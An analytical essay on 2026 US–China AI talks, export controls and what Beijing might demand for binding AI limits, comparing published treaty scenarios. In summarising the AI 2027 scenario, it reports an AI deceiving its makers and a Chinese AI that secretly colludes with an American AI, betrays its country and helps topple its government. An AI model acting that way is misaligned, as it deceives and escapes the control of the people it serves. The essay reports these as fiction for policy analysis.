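# What Beijing would likely demand in exchange for binding limits on AI

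## What would be traded, and where do US–China talks on AI stand?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and any treaty to restrain that work would need both of them. No government has yet proposed such a treaty to Beijing, so we have to infer what China would ask for in return for signing. The evidence is what Chinese officials demand in public and the bargains they have struck before.

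Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times since May 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their officials have opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits on AI development.

### What counts as a binding limit

A binding AI limit is a commitment between states that caps or forbids some AI development and that comes with verification or penalties.

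One possible limit is a cap on training compute, the processing power used to train an AI model. Training usually takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months while software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations this takes, so two governments could agree that nobody on their territory may train a model with more than, say, 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach that number in about 29 days, and 10,000 would need more than nine months. Inspectors could check compliance partly from chip counts and electricity use. A fixed cap would become less restrictive over time, though, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation.

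Another possible limit is a ban on fully automated AI research, which would forbid developers to let AI systems propose, run and judge the experiments that lead to the next AI system without a person making the decisions. This would be harder to police because, from the outside, a data centre full of automated researchers looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors would need some way to see what the chips are running.

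Most of what governments do about AI falls well short of a binding limit. In a dialogue, officials exchange views and perhaps testing methods. A hotline or incident channel lets one side alert the other when something has gone wrong. A statement of principle records a shared belief, as when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Any of these might lead to a limit, but a government can take part in all of them and still train whatever model it likes.

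### Deals, prices and preconditions

In an isolated deal, each side gives and receives concessions only on AI. Both governments might accept the same training cap and the same inspectors, for instance, and exchange nothing else. In a package deal, a government makes a concession on one issue in return for a concession on another. China might accept the cap, for example, in exchange for US tariff cuts. Diplomats call it linkage when a government makes agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another. Chips are harder to classify because AI runs on them, but permission to buy them is a concession on trade and technology policy, so a bargain that swaps chip licences for a training cap is a package deal.

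A concession is something a state wants in return for signing, while a precondition is conduct it requires to stay in the talks. If Beijing will sign only once Washington lifts some of its chip restrictions, lifting them is a concession. If Beijing would walk out the next time Washington blacklists a large Chinese company, holding off on blacklisting is a precondition. A government can make a concession once, at signing, but it has to honour a precondition for as long as the talks last, and an agency with no part in the AI talks could break one by accident.

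### What US export controls cover

Relief from US export controls is an obvious candidate for what Beijing would demand. Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology to China, and the department often refuses. The rules also apply to many foreign companies, because they cover some goods made abroad with American technology.

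The best-known controls are on chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, cannot sell its best products to Chinese customers. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese firms were ordering few.

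Washington also restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that manufacturers stack beside an AI processor. Even a fast processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so Chinese firms cannot build competitive AI chips without HBM.

The US also controls sales of chipmaking equipment, such as the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. These controls target China's ability to make its own chips, so their effects last longer than those of a refusal to sell finished chips. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April, would restrict equipment sales further. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said such measures were probably "a pretty big red line for China".

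A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this practice, known as remote access. Finally, while the other controls target particular products, the department's Entity List targets customers, naming foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence.

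Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the restrictions "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" in the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes a more divided picture inside China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote there that China's top AI firms want American chips, above all for work where domestic ones are no real substitute, while security officials fear dependence on them. Beijing had slowed purchases of H200 chips that Washington was ready to allow. Chinese companies plainly want more chips, then, but the Chinese state wants them with reservations.

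### The talks of 2026

The year's first summit, held in Beijing in May, produced plans for two standing bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and a new phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". On AI, it produced little beyond talk. Lee described a discussion of a safety protocol, which she thought had gained momentum partly because of Anthropic, an American AI developer. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had released a model called Mythos to a limited set of users because of its skill at cyberattack. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. Lee thought they had since come to worry that American firms would hold powerful cyber tools that China could not get, while Chinese telecom and logistics networks were exposed to them. That would give Beijing its own reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. Paul Triolo,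 also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the summit had shown the need for a real dialogue on frontier AI, which suggests he did not think one existed yet.

In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue in New York during a round of trade talks, and Xi then made a three-day state visit to Washington. On 26 September the two governments published the outcomes, which China's foreign ministry listed as eight deliverables and understandings. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, those on AI were a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; "super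 intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as bringing no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The incident channel is the year's most concrete result, but it is still limited. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Chen Jing, of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends, suggested to Global Times that the channel give priority to cases where developers lose control of an advanced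 model, serious real-world harm and large-scale misuse across borders. Each report would cover the nature and scope of the incident, its likely source and the response, but would leave out model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and other commercial secrets. Even in that form, Washington would learn about a Chinese accident, but China would be free to continue the project that caused it.

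In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), another report on the speech, noted that the dialogue came without any commitment to slow AI development.

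Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version covers far less, because armed forces make many decisions that fall short of launching a major operation, including the choice of individual targets.

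The Chinese readout, the government's own published account of the meeting, doesn't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This applies to far more than the military, but it commits China to much less than a line about military decisions would. Xinhua also presents it as Xi's own remark. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

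The two accounts do not contradict each other, and Xi may well have agreed in the room. But Bessent was presenting the understanding as a major achievement of the trip, so he had a reason to put it strongly, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. For now, it is an oral statement of principle that only one of the two governments has described in public.

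The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. In early December it was still unclear whether officials had met that day and, if so, what came of it. The presidents' next chance to meet is the summit of the Group of 20 large economies, which Trump is hosting at his property near Miami on 14 and 15 December. ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026) reported plans for a one-on-one meeting between Trump and Xi there, their fourth since May. Trump has said Xi will come, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

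None of these results is a binding limit. The dialogue and the incident channel leave each country free to build what it wants. The Shenzhen understanding, if it holds, restricts one use of AI but does not limit how capable the systems become. Nobody has publicly proposed a way to verify it.

Trump has also spoken against going further, saying at the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety regulations and would work together on them, according to CNA.

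Beijing's position is less clear. The Shenzhen readout contains neither an objection to slowing AI down nor a request for it. According to the Los Angeles Times, China's stated aim is specialised AI throughout its industries rather than an all-powerful general system. If that is its real aim, China would give up little by signing a ban on superintelligence. A broad cap on compute would be harder to accept, because using AI throughout an economy also takes a great many chips. Lee expects Beijing to write guardrails for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, while speeding up their deployment, because it sees them as a chance to leapfrog the United States.

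### AI inside the trade talks

He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said on 24 September that the two sides had held the New York dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", the series of talks that covers tariffs and their trade truce. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) lists the other topics in that round: reciprocal tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027. A Chinese-language report of the same briefing, Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, names He Lifeng and Bessent as the lead negotiators for the AI dialogue. UDN reported that officials were preparing the November round under the trade mechanism as well.

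AI and trade already share a channel and a pair of negotiators, which removes a practical obstacle to linking them. He Lifeng can discuss model testing with Bessent and raise chip licences with him in the same meeting. A government that wanted an isolated deal would have reason to give AI its own delegation, with officials who have no authority over tariffs or chips. But the shared channel does not prove that Beijing means to link the two. The trade mechanism was already running and its two principals knew each other, so convenience may explain the choice.

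He would be raising them with Bessent, who has influence over the answer. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the 16 November chip rule, although the Commerce Department issued it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent had pushed for the rule for months, while the Commerce Department favoured a softer line.

US officials told the Los Angeles Times that export controls are not up for negotiation, but Remler expected the Chinese side to bring them up anyway. It is also unclear whether any American negotiator could deliver on chips. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington, and that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". She also thought Trump had less room to keep his promises after 3 November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

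## What does Beijing get in the published scenario deals?

If the talks ever moved on to limits, negotiators could draw on scenarios published by several groups alarmed by advanced AI, which describe how the United States and China might agree to restrain it. None of the writers speaks for Beijing, so their deals are not evidence of what China would demand. They do show what people who want such a deal think would persuade China to sign, and whether those people have allowed for concessions.

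The best known of these documents, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a forecast. It describes a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the race continues and humanity does not survive. In the other, the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down an AI that has been deceiving its makers and rebuilds more carefully, and the American and Chinese governments agree on a treaty in July 2028.

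In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation. In this one, the deal comes before superintelligence, and American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the first scenario and contributed some text to the second, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else, including China's leaders, has to behave believably. The group could therefore take American consent for granted but had to find reasons for China to agree.

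*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains legal articles with commentary and is a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer their numbers as guesses.

### What the deals would limit

The draft treaty is by far the strictest. Each country would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is 20 times the cap. Developers planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first have to report it to a new international agency and submit the training code. Smaller runs would need no approval.

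The treaty would also require anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to keep it at a site that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and mid-sized companies as well as the largest tech companies. Governments would have 120 days to find and move every such cluster.

Plan A lets AI advance up to a capability limit, which the two governments would raise at the same time and at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would go on training models in data centres that both governments audit. In the mid-2030s the governments would pause at AIs about as able as top human geniuses, and use them to work out how to make more powerful AIs safe.

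The deal also covers the wider economy. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. The ratio of America's economy to China's would then rise by 25 per cent a year, or about ninefold in ten years. To prevent this, Plan A confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that nations would use a compute trading system to cap growth at one doubling a year.

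The treaty in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 limits little. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI, under an enforcement system that their AIs design together. Robot production and economic growth then continue at enormous speed. The "slowdown" refers to OpenBrain's own decision in 2027 to stop and reassess. Because China accepts so little limitation under the treaty, the ending is weaker evidence than its name suggests of what Beijing would demand in exchange for a binding limit.

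What Beijing would give up depends heavily on the design. Under the draft treaty, it would lose frontier training altogether but might keep much of the specialised, industrial AI that it claims to want most. The agency could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but these would need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so Beijing would have to win nine other votes. Under Plan A, it could keep developing general AI but would lose its secrecy and any chance of pulling ahead.

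### Why China signs

In the first scenario, China wants a treaty almost a year before it gets one. By August 2027 AI systems are doing most of the research that produces the next AI systems, so a small lead compounds. American companies own 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 10 per cent. DeepCent is about two months behind. Chinese diplomats approach the Americans about arms control without success, because Washington would rather widen its lead.

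By December the US government has merged the compute of OpenBrain's domestic rivals into OpenBrain, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. Beijing now wants a mutual slowdown badly enough to consider war over it. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They agree on none of them because neither government wants to appear to give in or trusts the technology for checking on the other.

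This sequence suggests that fear alone may not produce a deal. In the scenario, China has about as much reason to be afraid as a government can have, yet the talks fail while the United States thinks it can win. They succeed only in July 2028, after both governments have come to rely on superhuman AI advisers, which negotiate the terms.

Plan A explains China's motives in more detail. In Alexander's account, an American president concludes that he cannot control the situation while the race continues, and proposes joint regulation. China accepts partly because it shares the American worries that progress is too fast, that AI is disrupting society, and that nobody can rule out human extinction. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

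*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, quotes a passage from it that explains this second motive. In 2029 the United States leads in AI capabilities, and its compute advantage will widen that lead. The scenario adds that "the more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind."

The draft treaty does much less to explain why governments would consent. It is meant for governments that have already recognised the danger, and in its preamble the signatories say they are alarmed that everyone could die. That is reasonable for a model treaty, but it is little help to a negotiator whose counterpart thinks the danger is real but smaller, or further off.

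### What China receives

The 2028 treaty in AI 2027 gives both countries "practically everything they want", but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify any terms, such as a tariff cut, lifted sanctions or a concession on Taiwan.

AI 2027 also describes a second, secret bargain. DeepCent's AI has its own goals and doesn't care about China. It offers to betray the country in exchange for a share of the resources of space, and the American AI accepts. Around 2030, the Chinese AI sabotages the Communist Party's attempt to put down pro-democracy protests, and the Party falls in a bloodless coup, within about two years of signing a treaty that seemed to meet its wishes. A federal world government follows, officially under the United Nations but obviously under American control. AI 2027 presents this as a forecast, not a recommendation, and it would do little to persuade Beijing to sign such a treaty.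 A Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that the terms on paper matter less than who controls the systems that enforce them.

Plan A offers China much more, nearly all of it in the form of AI. The most obvious benefit is parity, since both countries have the same ceiling, which rises for both together. China also gets American research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers should publish essentially everything about how they train their models, including designs, training methods and safety techniques. Chinese developers would have to publish too, but China would learn more from the exchange because it is behind. Kokotajlo wants this result, as one of his four principles is that other companies and countries should be able to catch up.

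China would also gain the ability to destroy new American data centres. Plan A warns that the deal might collapse after both countries have spent years building more data centres, and that the race would then resume faster than before. It therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy what the other has built since signing. Each might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each could build in a third country within its rival's reach, such as Mongolia for the Americans and Canada for the Chinese. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

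This is a large concession to Beijing, and Beijing would have to make the same one in return. The critic points out that a Chinese leader would be trading a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that an erratic American president could wreck a growing part of China's economy. An American leader would worry that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might one day gain by triggering the destruction on purpose.

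Finally, Plan A leaves the Party in charge of China. Alexander writes that China's paramount leader would still make the day-to-day decisions even after the two countries hand their nuclear weapons to trustworthy AI around 2040. Beijing's first concern is its own survival, so it may value this promise more than any of the technical terms, but it would also find this promise the hardest to enforce.

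The draft treaty would give China a permanent seat on the new agency's council, along with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. This seat carries less power than China's Security Council seat, which comes with a veto. On the agency's council, each member has one vote and a simple majority can order a surprise inspection. The treaty also lets its members own and run supervised AI chips. This works more as a penalty for staying out than as a reward for joining, because members deny such chips, and the means to make them, to any country outside the treaty.

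### Chips, export controls and Taiwan

All three documents mention chips, but only AI 2027 shows what happens to US export controls from one round of talks to the next. Washington tightens them in August 2027 to protect its lead. When the December talks fail, it tightens them again and requires every chip to carry tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. Washington uses the restrictions throughout to compete with China, and nobody offers to relax them in exchange for a Chinese signature.

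Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control who receives advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them. Alexander names Nvidia, Huawei, Intel, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its Chinese counterpart SMIC. The governments would order all of them to deliver only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check compliance. Alexander describes this as a tighter version of the existing controls, except that both countries would take part.

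He understates that difference. The United States now decides alone which chips China may buy, whereas under joint control China would help decide where American chips go. Beijing might well value this more than a batch of export licences, which Washington can cancel at any time.

The same clause affects Taiwan. Alexander describes the chip companies and factories as being in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and his list includes TSMC, which makes Taiwan one of those client states. Auditing TSMC jointly would mean Chinese inspectors working in Taiwanese factories under an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. The authors treat this as a technical requirement for tracking chips, but it would look like a political concession in Taipei, and probably in Beijing too.

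In AI 2027, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan once China starts to fall behind, because the island's TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. By December 2027 Beijing is considering war if it cannot get a slowdown, and AI 2027 notes that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Taiwan is therefore part of China's leverage, and Washington never offers it in a deal.

| Document | What it limits | Why Beijing signs | What Beijing receives | Chips, export controls and Taiwan |
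|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Which AI systems the chips in both countries can run | Fear of a decisive US lead, then the advice of its own AI | "Practically everything", with no list of terms; later the Party falls | US tightens controls when talks fail; Taiwan is an invasion target |
| Plan A, as described in *Introducing Plan A* and by 80,000 Hours | Capability, under a shared and rising ceiling; speed of AI-driven growth | Shared fears, and an enforced tie is better than losing | Parity, US research, time to catch up, the power to destroy new US data centres | Joint control of chip supply, with TSMC among the manufacturers |
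| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations; unmonitored chip clusters | Assumes that governments already recognise the danger | A permanent council seat without a veto; supervised use of AI chips | Members deny AI chips and the means to make them to non-members |

### Do the scenarios leave out the price?

Critics often complain that such scenarios treat AI in isolation, as if Beijing would give up a strategic technology without raising anything else it wants from Washington. The complaint is fair in the case of AI 2027, which explains in detail why China wants a treaty and how the two sides enforce it, but covers everything China gets in half a sentence. That brevity may be sensible in a story about AI, but it leaves readers unable to use the scenario to estimate what Beijing would demand.

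The charge is less fair to Plan A. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes nearly the opposite criticism. Friedman argues that Plan A gives China much of what would make a deal attractive: algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks these are the concessions Washington would be most likely to refuse. On this reading, Plan A does include concessions to Beijing, but it obscures how large they are by assuming an American president wise enough to grant them.

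Friedman seems right about this. The rule that America makes only good choices matters most when a real president would have to explain to Congress why American companies must publish their methods for Chinese competitors to read. The authors themselves give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours.

Plan A is close to an isolated deal, because most of what China gains is AI research, AI parity and influence over AI infrastructure. The chip clause fits that label less well, because giving China a say over Nvidia's and TSMC's customers would be hard to reconcile with keeping today's export controls on China. Kokotajlo's list of useful first steps for American policymakers includes "enforcing or repealing export controls". Enforcing them would increase the pressure on China to sign, while repealing them would give away something China might have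 made concessions to get.

The draft treaty also offers Beijing gains within AI, but smaller ones. Both countries would face the same cap, set low enough for either to reach, so the American lead in training would no longer matter much. But permission to own chips is worth less to China than the ability to buy them, and a Chinese negotiator would want to know whether Nvidia could sell to Chinese customers without a licence under the treaty.

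An equal ceiling on capability would also leave China at a disadvantage, because it makes the best Chinese model as good as the best American one but does not give China as many chips to run it on. In AI 2027, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's compute and China has 10 per cent, so the American companies could run about seven copies of an equally good system for every Chinese copy. That is a serious advantage if the systems do research, design weapons and staff factories. Plan A's limits on growth are meant to address this. Under a deal without a similar measure, Beijing would have a strong reason to ask for chips, even if it cared only about AI.

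Under Plan A, Beijing could demand new concessions each time the two countries negotiate a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* complains that they have no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban that binds both countries. The critic doubts that either government would give a rival such power over its economy without a better way to settle disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but thought even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation.

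The looseness does have an advantage for Beijing, though. If each new technique requires a fresh agreement between the presidents, China can ask for something in return each time. Under a treaty with fixed thresholds, the two countries would have to agree at the start on more of what China gets.

### Is fear a sufficient reason to sign?

There is a good defense of scenarios that leave out what Beijing would demand in return. If both governments believe that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, each gains from a limit whatever else it gets. And if China expects to lose the race, a deal that keeps it level with the United States is itself a valuable concession, possibly worth more than any tariff cuts. On this view, it would be odd for Beijing to reject a limit because Washington had offered nothing on trade.

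This argument rests on several assumptions, and the critic is unsure of three. China would have to expect the American lead, which he puts at about eight months, to last or grow. Such a lead would have to bring dominance across the board, and Chinese leaders would have to see this coming in time. He points out that China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. He thinks a rising and confident power is unlikely to conclude within a few years that only one of the most invasive agreements in history can save it.

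The Plan A author who replied conceded that if China catches up, or fails to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, that "significantly undermines our argument for why they'd want a deal". He added that a closer race would make the United States keener on a deal, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a limit. He is right, but the more one government fears losing, the more the other expects to win, and a treaty needs both to sign. Shared fear of losing control of AI avoids this problem because it can grow on both sides together. The case for a deal without side payments is therefore much stronger if it rests on loss of control than on the race.

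Beijing's known current views partly support the argument. Xi's call for human control of AI and the Chinese alarm about Mythos both suggest real fear, but the alarm points towards rules on misuse and crisis communication, which would constrain China far less than a cap. And if Beijing were convinced that it would soon lose its independence for lack of compute, it probably would not have slowed its purchases of H200 chips, unless it feared depending on an American supplier even more.

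China's decision-makers would also have to share this fear. The campaign group Control.AI proposes a treaty in *A Narrow Path*. *Local detours on a narrow path*, written for a critique exercise run by the research group Apart Research, argues that the treaty would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. The same could be true of any plan that assumes China will act as a single decision-maker and change its position when the evidence changes.

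Beijing must also see no easier alternative to a deal. In AI 2027, Chinese officials consider stealing the American model again and attacking Taiwan. Waiting is easier than either if American and Chinese models stay close in capability. Kokotajlo has moved towards a plan that would make waiting more comfortable for China. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress mostly piggybacks on American progress. If so, Washington could go first without giving up its lead. But the race would then become less frightening for China before it had signed anything, which would weaken the fear that is supposed to make it negotiate.

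Finally, Beijing would have to expect the deal to last. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran survived for barely two years, and he treats collapse as the largest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A. Plan A proposes verification so thorough that neither side needs to trust the other. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. If those figures hold up, they answer the worry about cheating, but a future president could still openly withdraw. The kill switches are meant to deter withdrawal by making it damaging, but China would suffer some of the damage too.

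Even if all these conditions hold and China would sign for nothing, it might still ask for something. If escaping the race were worth 10 to Beijing and 20 to Washington (invented numbers), Beijing would gain even without a side payment. But Washington would also gain if it paid Beijing anything less than 20, and Beijing would know that. Shared danger makes a deal more likely because it widens the range of terms that both sides would accept. Where the terms fall within that range depends on which side seems more willing to walk away.

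The two scenarios differ sharply on which side needs a deal more. In AI 2027, China is desperate and has little to bargain with except the threat of war. In Plan A, the American president approaches China because he has decided that he cannot slow down safely without it. Chinese negotiators would probably notice this, and the better they understood his position, the more they could demand in return for cooperating.

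Washington's reluctance could increase Beijing's demands in another way. Friedman argues that a deal which preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment". If he is right, and Washington also refuses the parity and shared research that Plan A offers, concessions on AI alone would not make signing worthwhile for China. Washington would also have to offer concessions on chips, tariffs, blacklists or Taiwan.

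## What has Beijing officially demanded on technology and on the terms of arms control?

Chinese officials have publicly complained about American technology controls for years, so chips would almost certainly come up if the two governments negotiated a limit on AI. It is harder to tell whether Beijing would refuse to sign unless Washington eased the controls. The best evidence is China's behavior in AI talks so far and what it generally asks for in arms control.

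### Containment and the right to development

Xi raised the controls with Biden at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that US export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions were seriously hurting China's legitimate interests. He argued that holding back Chinese technology was a way to contain the country and deprive its people of their right to development. He wanted Washington to take "tangible steps" to lift its unilateral sanctions.

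Taken literally, that request doesn't cover export controls, which Xi had listed separately from sanctions. He probably meant both, since he was asking for fair treatment of Chinese businesses in general, but he didn't name a specific measure.

According to a US official quoted by Asia Business Daily, Biden told Xi that the United States would not provide technology that China could use against the American military. The Chinese readout doesn't mention this. The two presidents were partly addressing different concerns, because Biden was worried about weapons and Xi was defending economic growth, but the same chips can be used for both.

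A year later, at his last meeting with Biden, in Lima, Xi presented the complaint as a principle. In the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), he names "China's development right" as one of four red lines, along with Taiwan, democracy and human rights, and China's path and system. He also says that neither country should deprive the other of development "so as to maintain its leading status", and criticises "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. The demand was more solemn than the year before but less specific, since the readout contains no request to lift any particular restriction.

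Observers disagree about how new the red lines were. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought a Chinese president first used them in Lima, after Foreign Minister Wang Yi had raised them with his American counterpart. The foreign ministry's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), dates them to Xi's meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats them as Xi's attempt to set terms for the second Trump administration. The ministry is the better authority on what Xi said in Bali, and he may well have repeated it in Lima with Trump in mind. If the ministry's date is right, Xi declared development a red line within weeks of Washington's October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment.

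China has made the same argument to the rest of the world. In October 2023, a month before Woodside, Xi launched the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a one-page statement of principles that China later circulated at the United Nations. In it, China says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to US chip controls.

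The Initiative includes some restraint. In it, China calls for risk-based testing, supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, and wants developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not propose to cap or pause anything. Xi used almost the same words about human control in Washington and Shenzhen in the autumn of 2026. Because that position was already three years old, his remarks are weaker evidence of new alarm in Beijing than they might seem.

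China's later diplomacy on AI has concentrated on spreading the technology. In January 2025 foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that since the Initiative China had promoted a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building (helping poorer countries acquire and use AI) and had set up a group of friendly states to pursue the same goal. He was responding to new American rules on exports of AI chips and model parameters. In Xinhua's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*, he accuses Washington of misusing export controls to "maliciously suppress" China and of depriving developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress.

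The commerce ministry uses the same vocabulary. In October 2025 its spokesperson He Yongqian said the United States was coercing other countries to join in "suppressing and containing China" through its semiconductor controls, according to the newsletter Sinocism. She was defending China's own new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, so Beijing doesn't object to export controls as such.

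### The reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Chinese officials had to respond to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, arguing that AI companies should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar appeals the same weekend. Amodei wrote that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. But he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

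Guo replied on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" serve no one's interest, and that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). As Xinhua reports his answer, he didn't mention chips, set any conditions or say whether China would slow down.

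KPBS reported blunter statements from other Chinese sources. A top security official had written the day before that "certain nations" were using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing an AI monopoly, but it was responding to a different accusation, that Chinese developers had copied the capabilities of American models by training their own models on the outputs.

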